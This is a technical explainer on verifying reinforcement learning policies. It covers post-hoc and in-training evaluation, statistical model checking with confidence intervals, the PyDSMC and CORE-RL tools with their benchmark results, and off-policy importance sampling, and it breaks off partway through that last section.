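# Verifying reinforcement learning policies: evaluation after training and evaluation built into training

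## Policies, evaluation and why the two are usually separated

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error how to act. It takes an action, observes the result, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use reinforcement learning for problems with many steps, such as driving a vehicle or managing an energy supply, where it may become clear only much later whether an early decision was good. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. People need to know how well a policy performs before they rely on it, and finding that out is a separate job from training it.

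A small driving game called Racetrack illustrates all the parts. It began as a pen-and-paper game, and researchers now use it as a much simplified model of autonomous driving. Gros, Höller and colleagues (2020) give the rules in *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. A car starts at rest on a random cell of the start line of a grid map. At each step it can change its speed by −1, 0 or +1 in each of the two directions, which makes nine possible actions, then it moves in a straight line to a new cell. The road is wet, so with probability 0.1 the chosen acceleration has no effect. The car crashes if it lands on or passes through a wall, or if it leaves the map. It wins if it stops on the goal line or drives across it.

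### The basic terms

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines it by five things: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. A Racetrack state therefore includes the car's velocity as well as its position, because two cars on the same cell, one at speed 1 and the other at speed 5, have very different prospects. Under the transition function, if a car is moving two cells per step and the policy chooses to accelerate by one, the car moves three cells with probability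 0.9 and two with probability 0.1, a difference that can decide the outcome just before a bend.

A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. Many policies are deterministic and always take the same action in the same state. In most current work a neural network computes the policy, so nobody can read the rule off the way one reads a table. An episode is one run of the policy from a start state to an end, which in Racetrack is normally the goal or a crash. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

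$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here r_t is the reward for the action at step t, and T is the number of steps. Gros and colleagues give a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a crash and 0 for every other step. With γ = 0.99, a car that reaches the goal on its 20th step has a return of 0.99¹⁹ × 100, or about 82.6. If it takes 40 steps, the return is about 67.6, so discounting gives the quicker route a higher return.

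Chance affects every episode, and one return therefore reveals little. The value of a state under a policy is the return to expect on average when the policy starts there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

Averaging the value over the possible start states gives a single figure for the whole policy, usually written J(π). *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) uses "return" for the expected sum, while *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025) uses it for the sum from one run. The distinction matters in practice because an evaluator observes the sums from individual runs and has to infer the value from them.

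People often want to know something other than a policy's value. In Racetrack, the aim is to reach the goal with the highest possible probability, and the obvious reward would be 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2024) explains why that reward works badly. Without discounting, a slow route to the goal earns as much as a fast one, and on large maps the reward comes so seldom that standard algorithms have little to learn from. Developers therefore train on a proxy objective, a reward that stands in for what they want. The 100 and −50 above are such a proxy. The game doesn't fix those numbers, and the 2024 paper sets the penalty for hitting a wall at −20.

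A proxy reward can favor the wrong policy. Suppose a fast policy reaches the goal in 85% of episodes and crashes in the other 15%, while a careful policy reaches it in 95% and crashes in 5%. Every episode ends on step 20 under the fast policy and on step 60 under the careful one. With rewards of 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for crashing, and γ = 0.99, the fast policy has a value of about 64 and the careful one about 51. Training on this reward would therefore favor the fast policy, even though it crashes three times as often. A larger penalty helps up to a point. At −1,000 the careful policy has the higher value, but at −2,000 both values are negative, so a car that never leaves the start line does better with a return of 0.

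Training also produces many policies. The learning algorithm changes the policy thousands of times, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. They usually also repeat the whole run with different training seeds. A training seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and it affects such things as the network's initial weights and the random actions the car tries. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce quite different policies, so a result for the algorithm may not hold for the particular policy someone plans to use.

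### Train first, evaluate afterwards

Developers usually train until the reward stops improving, choose one of the policies that training produced, and freeze it. They begin the main evaluation only after that. This evaluation is post-hoc, meaning that it starts after training has ended and does not influence what the policy learned.

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) describe a careful way to separate evaluation from training for safety-critical machines. Before training, the development team writes a training plan and an internal test plan. It may build several candidate policies, even with different reward functions, and it uses the internal tests to pick the best. A separate verification team then tests that candidate under its own plan, which the developers cannot see while they work. In the paper's example, a wheeled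 vehicle must reach a destination without hitting an obstacle. The developers plan 1,000 trials with randomly placed objects. The verifiers plan 500 trials of the same kind and another 250 in which the vehicle starts close to the obstacle, where failure is more likely.

Evaluating a policy after training became standard partly because it is simple. The learning algorithm needs only a reward, and the evaluator needs only a policy that stays the same from one test to the next. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues point out that the returns in a training curve, by contrast, reflect exploration (actions the program tries in order to learn more), small samples, and a policy that keeps changing.

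Evaluating a policy after training also suits independent testers. They can write their own scenarios, and developers who have never seen those scenarios cannot tune the policy to pass them. A regulator or a customer can test the policy this way without taking part in the training.

Finally, a finished policy suits black-box testing, in which the tester supplies situations and watches the behaviour without looking inside the network. Most reinforcement learning simulators share an interface with two basic functions: "reset" starts an episode, and "step" carries out one action and returns what happened. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool that requires only these two functions from the simulator, so it can test policies from many different training algorithms. Some testing methods can judge a run from observations and actions alone, but others need the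 policy's internal states, which an outside tester may not have access to.

### What remains difficult

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies two questions in evaluating a trained policy: whether it avoids safety violations, and whether it performs well from a wide variety of states. Four problems make these questions hard to answer.

Running a policy to evaluate it may be slow or dangerous. The simplest way to estimate a policy's value is to run many episodes and average their returns. Deshmukh and colleagues note that this estimate is unbiased but can require a prohibitive number of runs. In a computer game, those runs take only computing time, but with a real car, each failure the tester hopes to learn from is a collision. Simulation removes the danger, but the estimate then depends on the simulator's accuracy. Imrie and colleagues ask that a simulator reproduce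 the real dynamics and cover the conditions in which the machine will work, both of which someone has to check.

When a new policy cannot be run, an evaluator can estimate its performance from records of a different policy, called the behaviour policy (off-policy evaluation). But those records may not cover what the new policy does. Suppose a log holds thousands of episodes of cautious drivers who always took the wide road round the map, and the new policy cuts through a narrow gap. None of the logged episodes passes through it, so any estimate for the new policy depends on assumptions about what happens in the gap, where the policy is most likely to crash.

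Averages can hide rare failures. García and Fernández repeat an example from earlier work in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ. The first policy is better on average, but its return can fall to 44 + 2γ, while the second policy's return never falls below 310 + 2γ. Averaging over start states can also hide failures. If a car reaches the goal with probability 0.99 from nineteen start cells and 0.20 from the twentieth, the average is still about 0.95. Policies are especially prone to rare failures because their own actions determine which states they reach. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that small errors can build up over a long episode until the system reaches an unsafe state, even if each decision looked sound. They conclude that tests alone cannot rule out such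 failures.

The last difficulty is that ordinary training rewards a policy's performance, but not whether that performance can be estimated afterwards. Two policies may have the same value while one behaves so regularly that ten test episodes predict the rest, and the other is excellent in most situations but erratic in a few. They differ in what Deshmukh and colleagues call evaluability, meaning how small the error is when a given method estimates a policy's value. They argue that evaluability is "left to chance" when a policy is trained first and evaluated afterwards.

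More money helps with some of these problems by paying for test episodes, better simulators and sometimes better logs. But it cannot change a policy that is hard to measure, and fixing a weakness found after training may mean repeating much of the training. This is the main argument for evaluating earlier.

### Evaluation inside training

In-loop evaluation tests the policy during training, and the results affect the policy that training produces. The test may measure something other than the training reward. It is separate from the "policy evaluation" step in many learning algorithms, which estimates values in order to decide how to change the policy. People use the results of in-loop evaluation in four ways, and the differences matter when judging a claim that a policy "was evaluated throughout training".

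Selecting a checkpoint is the use of evaluation that interferes least with training. Developers test the saved copies of the policy and keep the best one, without changing how the policy learns. In Racetrack, they could measure the probability of reaching the goal at every tenth checkpoint and keep the copy that scores highest, which need not be the last. Selection can find a good policy only if training produced one at some point.

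Steering goes further because it uses the test results to change later training. If tests show that the car usually crashes when it starts in the north-east corner, the next round of training can start more episodes there. Gros, Müller and colleagues alternate learning with scheduled tests, or evaluation stages, to steer training this way. The tests can measure the real aim, reaching the goal, while the learning algorithm still uses the proxy reward. The real aim therefore has some influence on training even where it would make a poor reward.

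Training a policy to be easier to evaluate changes the training objective. In evaluation-aware reinforcement learning, Deshmukh and colleagues subtract a penalty for the gap between the policy's actual returns and the evaluator's estimate of them. While a car given extra practice where it is weak still learns only to collect reward, a car trained with this penalty may give up some reward to become more predictable. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much someone needs the estimate.

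Blocking an update means testing a changed policy before it replaces the current one, and keeping the current one if the new one fails. This matters most when a machine keeps learning while in use, because each update would otherwise put an untested policy in control. The process Imrie and colleagues describe applies the same idea more coarsely. If no candidate meets the safety requirements, development cannot proceed and the team may have to return to an earlier stage. Blocking prevents harm only as reliably as the test detects it, and a very strict test may stop the policy from improving at all.

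In all four uses, the test influences which policy emerges, so a good score on it is weaker evidence than the same score on an independent test. A policy evaluated during training therefore still needs a final test, on scenarios and random draws that played no part in training or selection.

### Two meanings of safety

Much of the work on testing during training belongs to safe reinforcement learning. García and Fernández define this field as learning policies that maximise expected return where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Meeting these requirements during learning is a separate demand from meeting them in deployment.

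Safety during training concerns the harm a learner does while it learns, and safety of the finished policy concerns what happens once training is over. A physical car that tries random accelerations during training will hit real walls, so developers may limit what it can try, give it demonstrations to start from, or let a teacher step in. Neither kind of safety guarantees the other, so a paper that reports "safe" learning may have shown only one of them. A car that learns in a simulator can crash many times without hurting anyone and still end up with a safe policy, while a car that never crashed in training because a supervisor always braked for it may crash once the supervisor is gone.

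The most common formal tool in the field applies to both. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) to the reward, and asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit d:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

In Racetrack, the cost could be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If costs are not discounted, J_c(π) is the probability of a crash, and d = 0.05 allows one crash in twenty episodes. An advantage over the −50 penalty is that the developer states the acceptable risk directly instead of guessing which penalty will produce it.

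The limit applies to an average, however, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash, even on most runs from one rare start cell. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast it with an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every step, as when a car must always keep a minimum distance from other vehicles. Such a constraint is much harder to guarantee while a policy is still learning, and engineers often enforce it with a separate safety filter that overrides unsafe actions. Even with a limit on expected cost, somebody still has to estimate J_c(π), and the four difficulties of evaluation apply to the cost just as they do to the return.

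## Testing a finished policy by running it

Running a finished policy many times gives an estimate of its performance, and statistical model checking adds a margin of error. The tester runs the policy in a simulator, estimates a probability or an average from the episodes, and reports an interval around the estimate with a confidence level such as 95%. A 95% confidence level means that if testers repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value.

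Like other black-box tests, this one needs only the policy's actions. It can also be used on large problems. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022) tested Racetrack cars on finer and finer versions of one map, the largest with almost 150 million states. The number of episodes they needed from each start cell hardly rose with map size, although each episode took longer.

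### From a claim to an interval

A test starts with a claim about something that can be measured in every episode. In Racetrack, the claim could concern the mean return, the probability of reaching the goal, or the probability of a crash. A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a car that never moves never crashes but also never reaches the goal, so Gros and colleagues measured both probabilities.

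The tester then fixes the start states, the amount of noise, the maximum episode length and the simulator version, since changing any of these can change the result. In the Racetrack study, the cars learned on a road where 20% of accelerations failed, and the testers raised this to 50% as a stress test. They also computed the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy could achieve on the slippery road. The trained car came close to it only near the goal line, so the road alone could not explain the poor results. The testers ran a separate test from each cell of the map and drew the results as a heat map, so that an average would not hide a bad start cell.

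Before running the policy, the tester chooses an acceptable error and a confidence level. The Racetrack study used an error of 0.01 and a confidence level of 95%.

The episodes must be independent, so each one needs its own random draws. If a tester generates ten obstacle layouts and runs 100 episodes on each, those 1,000 episodes provide much less information about new layouts than 1,000 episodes on 1,000 different layouts would, and the usual formulas give an interval that is too narrow. In the extreme case, a deterministic policy in a simulator without noise repeats the same episode every time it starts from the same state.

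The report should then give the result with everything needed to interpret it. For example, it might say, "The car reached the goal in 950 of 1,000 episodes, with random start cells and 10% slip. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 93.5% to 96.3%." This result supports the claim that the car reaches the goal at least 90% of the time. It would not support a claim of at least 95%, even though 95% of the episodes succeeded, because the interval extends below 95%.

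### Which method to use

Hoeffding's inequality is the easiest method to calculate by hand. It works for any outcome that always lies between two known limits a and b, and it gives the number of episodes n in advance:

$$n \ge \frac{(b-a)^2 \,\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

ε is the acceptable error and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For a probability, the range b − a is 1, so an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 episodes, and an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence takes 26,492. Nearly all the increase comes from the smaller error, because halving the error quadruples the number of episodes. For a mean return, the range matters as much as the error. With Racetrack returns between −50 and 100, an error of 5 at 95% confidence takes 1,660 episodes.

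For estimating probabilities, the Clopper-Pearson interval is a better choice than Hoeffding's inequality. It uses the exact distribution of the number of successes in n independent episodes, and it contains every success rate under which the observed count would not be too unlikely. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality needs 18,445 episodes and Clopper-Pearson at most 9,701. With the same number of episodes, the Clopper-Pearson interval is much narrower when the success rate is close to 0 or 1.

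Student's t interval is the one most people learn first. It takes the sample mean and adds a margin on each side:

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the observed returns and t is a constant close to 2 for 95% confidence. The tester doesn't need to know the limits of the return, and the interval is usually narrow. But its coverage is only approximate, because it assumes that averages of n returns roughly follow a bell curve. Rare, extreme returns break that assumption. Budde and colleagues tried the closely related normal interval on a small model in which a very rare outcome carries a very large reward. With 500 runs, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true mean only about 39% of the time. Most sets of 500 runs never included the rare outcome, so nothing in the data showed that the estimate was wrong. A rare crash with a huge penalty would have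 the same effect on a policy's estimated value.

EBStop is a sequential method, which means that it decides after each episode whether to continue. It works for returns with known limits and aims at a relative error, such as 5% of the mean. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) describes the method and its guarantee: the estimate falls within the chosen relative error with at least the chosen probability. EBStop relies on a type of bound called an empirical Bernstein inequality, which takes account of how much the observed returns vary. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the version in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has this margin:

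$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat{v}\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where v̂ is the sample variance. If the policy behaves almost identically in every episode, the first term nearly vanishes. The second term remains, and for a return it grows in proportion to the range b − a.

| What the tester wants | Method | Is the coverage guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | Clopper-Pearson | Yes |
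| A mean return with known limits, to a chosen absolute error | Hoeffding | Yes |
| A mean return with known limits, from a fixed number of episodes | Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) | Yes |
| A mean return with known limits, to a chosen relative error | EBStop | Yes |
| A mean return without known limits | Student's t | No, only approximately |

The DKW method in the third row uses the whole distribution of observed returns. Its interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. All of these guarantees also require independent episodes and, for returns, correct limits on their possible values.

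The choice is not always clear from the software. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing statistical model checkers. Of the ten tools that could run until their estimate of a probability reached a chosen error, only two used a method with guaranteed coverage by default.

### Rare failures and early stopping

A policy that passes every test episode may still fail later. If it fails with probability p, it gets through n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Supporting a failure rate below p at 95% confidence requires this probability to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p episodes without a failure. About 3,000 such episodes therefore support a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million support a rate below 1 in a million. At one second per episode, 3 million episodes take 35 days on one computer. On a physical machine with one-minute episodes,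 they take almost six years. For very rare failures, testers therefore often use directed search, which actively looks for failures.

A good policy can also fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 episodes. After a failure, the tester needs more episodes to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a less demanding claim, a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. Supporting that claim takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten, and 2,275 with a hundred. The closer a policy's failure rate is to the threshold, the more episodes it takes to show whether the rate is above or below it.

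Working down such a list, adding episodes after each failure until the policy passes, weakens the guarantee if the tester uses the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound. GS and colleagues suggest increasing the sample adaptively in this way while certification still looks feasible. Take a policy with a failure rate just above 5%. A single test of 45 episodes wrongly certifies it about 10% of the time, which is the error rate the bound allows. But if the tester checks after 45, 77, 105 and 132 episodes and stops at the first pass, the chance of a wrong certificate rises to almost 20%.

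If a tester keeps sampling until an interval looks narrow enough, the stopping point depends on the data, and the ordinary guarantee does not cover that. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found this error in most earlier work on estimating the best achievable result when the transition probabilities are unknown. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, so the tester may stop at any time. On average their tool needed a fiftieth of the samples that the previous best method used, which suggests that valid early stopping need not take many samples. A simpler solution is to fix the number of episodes in advance. Budde and colleagues also describe a two-step version, in which the tester uses part of the permitted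 error on a rough first estimate, then sets the size of the main test from it.

### PyDSMC and its benchmarks

PyDSMC, a Python tool by Gros and colleagues, automates these choices for any simulator with the standard "reset" and "step" functions. The user specifies whether the quantity is a probability or a return, with or without known limits, and whether to fix the error or the number of episodes, and the tool selects a method. It uses the approximate methods by default, so a tester who wants guaranteed coverage has to request it.

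Its benchmark table covers eight environments, from a car on a hill to simulated walking robots. One result shows why testers should measure several quantities. In a version of Minigrid, an agent must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. The agent never collided with anything, but it reached the goal in only 49% of episodes. Episodes lasted 112 steps on average, out of a maximum of 144, and Gros and colleagues conclude that the agent often stood still until time ran out.

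The table also shows that guaranteed coverage can require many episodes even when returns vary little. In MountainCar, where a car must climb out of a valley, the discounted return had a mean of about 41 and a standard deviation of only 2, but EBStop still needed 80,000 episodes to estimate the mean to within 2.5%. Returns in this environment can in principle fall as low as −999, and a method with a guarantee has to allow for such rare episodes. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) proves that this requirement is unavoidable for one family of methods that permit early stopping. For returns between −B and B, their intervals need at least 4B ln(2/α)/ε episodes to reach an error ε at confidence 1 − α, even if every episode gives the same return.

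A tester may want to state a narrower range to save episodes, but a wrong range invalidates the guarantee. The benchmark table seems to contain such a mistake. For a racing environment called PGTG, the paper gives the limits of the undiscounted return as −100 and 150, but the measured mean is 208.79. The rewards it describes can add up to 250, with 100 for passing all the subgoals and 150 for reaching the goal. If the tool ran with the stated limits, the interval for that return has no guarantee, even though the table marks its method as sound.

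The approximate methods have a different weakness when every episode succeeds or every episode fails. The standard deviation is then zero, so the normal interval has no width. This is why the table lists MountainCar's probability of reaching the goal as 1.0, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.0 and convergence after the first 1,000 episodes. At that point, a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval would still have included failure rates up to about 0.4%.

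### CORE-RL: testing a policy from an outside supplier

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL, published in October 2026, for buyers who cannot inspect a policy's internals, such as a telecommunications operator buying software to control its antennas. The supplier keeps the neural network and the training reward secret, so the operator can only send observations and receive actions. The supplier may have trained the policy on a proxy objective that omits something the operator needs, or in a simulator that lacks the noise of the real telecommunications network.

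The buyer defines what counts as completing the task, a cost c for unsafe behaviour, and a budget d for the total cost of an episode. An episode τ then counts as a failure F(τ) = 1 if the policy does not complete the task or goes over the budget:

$$F(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{if the task fails or} \quad \sum_{t} c(s_t, a_t) > d$$

Combining the two conditions prevents a policy from looking safe merely because it achieves nothing. In an extreme example from the experiments, the PPO-trained version of the four-legged robot went over the cost budget in 97.5% of episodes without noise. With 5% noise added to its observations, it never went over the budget, but it failed the task in 85.7% of episodes, probably ending many of them before it could build up much cost.

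The experiments used three simulated environments from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot should run without breaking a speed limit. In SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal, a car and a simple point-shaped robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. GS and colleagues used four algorithms to train one policy each per environment. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that restrict how much a policy can change in one update. Their Lagrangian versions, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, also apply an adjustable penalty to keep the average cost under a limit, here 25.

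Every policy ran for 10,000 episodes in each test setting. It passed a setting if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%, with a cost budget of 100 per episode. The overall confidence level was 90%, which required a correction for running many tests at once. If each of nine bounds has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is much higher than 10%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the nine bounds, giving each 1.1%. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, explain that this works even when the results depend on one another. The Šidák correction requires independent results and allows only slightly more error per bound.

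These are the results without any added noise:

| Environment | Algorithm | Task failed | Over cost budget | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% | Fail |
| SafetyAnt | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | Fail |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
| SafetyAnt | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |
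| SafetyCar | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| SafetyCar | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Fail |
| SafetyCar | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% | Fail |
| SafetyCar | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Fail |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Fail |
| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% | Fail |
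| SafetyPointGoal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |

Only two of the twelve policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. PPO and TRPO almost always reached the goal in SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal, so they would have passed there if the task were the only criterion. PPO-Lagrangian would have passed in both environments on cost alone.

GS and colleagues trained with only one seed, so their results don't establish that TRPO-Lagrangian is the best algorithm. The 10,000 episodes give a precise estimate for each of these twelve policies, which is what a buyer needs, but running one policy for longer doesn't show how other policies trained with the same algorithm would perform.

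The narrowest failure was TRPO-Lagrangian in SafetyCar. Its observed failure rate was 0.0460, below the threshold of 0.05, but the upper confidence bound was 0.0510. The test therefore failed to show, at the required confidence, that the policy was safe enough, but it did not show that the policy was too dangerous. For a policy this close to the threshold, the estimate and the bound are more informative than the pass or fail result. Without the Bonferroni correction, a single test at 90% confidence would have given a bound of about 0.049, and the policy would have passed. With the correction, about 15,000 episodes would have been enough for it to pass if the failure rate had stayed the same. The policy did pass when the testers added 5% or 10% Gaussian noise to its actions, with failure rates of 0.0444 and 0.0435. Differences that small are well within chance, so they are not evidence that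 noise makes the car safer.

CORE-RL also uses Hoeffding's inequality to put a lower bound on the mean reward, but most of these bounds are too loose to be useful. In SafetyPointGoal with 5% action noise, the PPO policy had a mean reward of 26.45 and a lower bound of −273.54. This margin of 300 implies an assumed range of 20,000 for the returns. The margin matters little in SafetyAnt, where TRPO-Lagrangian's mean was 2,863, but it is more than ten times the mean in the other two environments. Reducing the margin to 3 with more data would take an impractical 100 million episodes. A justified range of 200 would give the same margin with the existing data. Even with the range of 20,000, the empirical Bernstein margin would be only about 25 if the returns had a standard deviation of 10.

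### A limit on the average and a limit on each episode

The most surprising result may be PPO-Lagrangian's in SafetyAnt. GS and colleagues trained this policy to keep its expected cost within a limit of 25, yet it went over a budget of 100 in 79.7% of test episodes. This is partly because the training limit applies only to the average, as in any constrained Markov decision process, while the test budget applies to each episode. For example, if 95 out of 100 episodes cost 20 and the other five cost 120, the average is 25, which satisfies the training limit, but 5% of the episodes are over the test budget.

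The TRPO-Lagrangian policies had almost the same mean cost in the three environments (29.7, 28.9 and 29.3), but the share of episodes over the budget was 0.0% in SafetyAnt, 3.0% in SafetyCar and 2.1% in SafetyPointGoal. A tester who knew only the mean costs would have missed this difference.

However, this cannot fully explain the 79.7%. Costs are never negative, so if 79.7% of episodes cost more than 100, the average must be at least 79.7, over three times the training limit of 25. The policy therefore probably broke the limit on the average as well. But training used a discount factor of 0.99 for costs, and if the limit applied to discounted cost, a long episode could stay within it and still build up a large undiscounted total. In either case, the name of the training algorithm did not reliably indicate how the policy behaved.

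The choice of budget also has a large effect on the result. GS and colleagues recalculated the results for TRPO-Lagrangian in SafetyAnt under small bounded disturbances. The upper bound on the failure rate, averaged across nine settings, was 3.2% with a budget of 100, 37.6% with a budget of 50, and 79.5% with a budget of 25, the budget used in training. A buyer should therefore fix the budget before seeing the results, and base it on how much harm is acceptable in a single episode.

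### Testing under noise and changed conditions

A policy that passes in a perfect simulator may fail when its sensors are inaccurate or its motors respond late. CORE-RL repeats the test with disturbances of different kinds and sizes. The conditions in which the policy still passes make up its operational design domain, the range in which the buyer can rely on it.

Noise in the observations raised failure rates far more than noise in the actions. TRPO-Lagrangian in SafetyPointGoal failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise, 3.0% with 10% Gaussian noise on its actions, and 38.9% with 5% noise on its observations. In SafetyAnt, 5% observation noise raised the failure rate from 0.8% to 92.0%, while 5% action noise raised it to 13.1%.

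The same policies did much better under disturbances that the paper calls adversarial. In SafetyPointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian passed all nine settings, with disturbances of up to 0.06. These numbers can't be compared directly with those for Gaussian noise, because the testers scaled the noise to the full range of each sensor, while the adversarial disturbances seem to be fixed amounts. Gaussian noise of 0.05 and an adversarial disturbance of 0.06 may therefore be very different in size. The attack also made no use of the policy's internal workings, which a determined attacker might try to exploit, so passing these tests doesn't show that the policy can withstand such an attacker.

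GS and colleagues also changed the physics in SafetyCar. When they varied mass and friction by 25% in either direction, TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate stayed between 4.6% and 5.3%. When they delayed its actions by five steps, it passed with a failure rate of 4.2%, but its mean reward was lower. The paper's main text describes this policy as unreliable under delay, but in the detailed results it passed in seven of the nine settings with a delay and narrowly failed in all three without one.

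Changing the layout of the surroundings affected the policies much more than changing the physics. On layouts labelled "mild", TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 18.9% of episodes, and PPO's failure rate rose from 19.5% to 90.9%. Both did somewhat better on layouts labelled "hard", failing in 15.8% and 68.3% of episodes, so the labels were a poor guide to difficulty for these policies.

GS and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction within each group of settings, not across the whole set of tests. The SafetyCar policies went through 75 settings in seven groups, and each group had its own 10% chance of containing a wrong bound. A buyer who wants 90% confidence in the whole set would have to divide the permitted error by 75, which widens every interval slightly. All the tests ran in simulation, so the bounds cover only the disturbances that the testers programmed.

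## Estimating performance from logged data

Off-policy evaluation can use existing records, such as the treatments a hospital's doctors chose or the advertisements a website showed. The evaluator can reweight the logged episodes to resemble those the new policy would produce, learn from the log how good each action is, or combine the two.

All of these methods need a log that contains everything relevant to the old decisions. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to the patients who look most ill, but the log omits how ill each patient looked. Patients on the drug will then die more often than patients with similar records who did not receive it, and the estimate will be too low for any policy that uses the drug. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes between whether the data are enough to determine a policy's value and how accurately an evaluator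 can estimate it. More records of the same kind improve only the accuracy.

### Reweighting logged episodes

Importance sampling gives each logged episode a weight that reflects how much more likely it would be under the new policy. The probability of an episode τ under a policy π is the probability of its start state, multiplied by the probability of every action and every next state:

$$P_{\pi}(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

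The behaviour policy, written π_b, has the same formula with its own action probabilities. When the evaluator divides one by the other, the start state and the transitions cancel:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_{\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The evaluator therefore doesn't need a model of the environment. Multiplying each return by its weight gives the right answer on average:

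$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[wG] = \sum_{\tau} P_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{P_{\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \sum_{\tau} P_{\pi}(\tau)\,G(\tau) = J(\pi)$$

Importance sampling requires the correct action probabilities of the behaviour policy, which generated the data, and that policy must sometimes take every action the new policy might take. Doctors don't record the probability of choosing each treatment, so in medicine an evaluator has to estimate it.

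Rawat works through a log of twelve four-step episodes about when to replace an engine. The behaviour policy kept or replaced the engine with equal probability, while the new policy always makes the same choice at a given mileage. At each step, an episode's weight therefore either doubles or falls to zero. Only one of the twelve episodes matched the new policy at all four steps. Its weight was 16 and its return was 2.224, so the estimate was 16 × 2.224 / 12, or about 2.97, compared with a true value of 2.05.

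Per-decision importance sampling makes better use of the same log. A reward cannot depend on later actions, so it needs only the ratios up to its own step:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_t^{i} \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k^{i} \mid s_k^{i})}{\pi_b(a_k^{i} \mid s_k^{i})}$$

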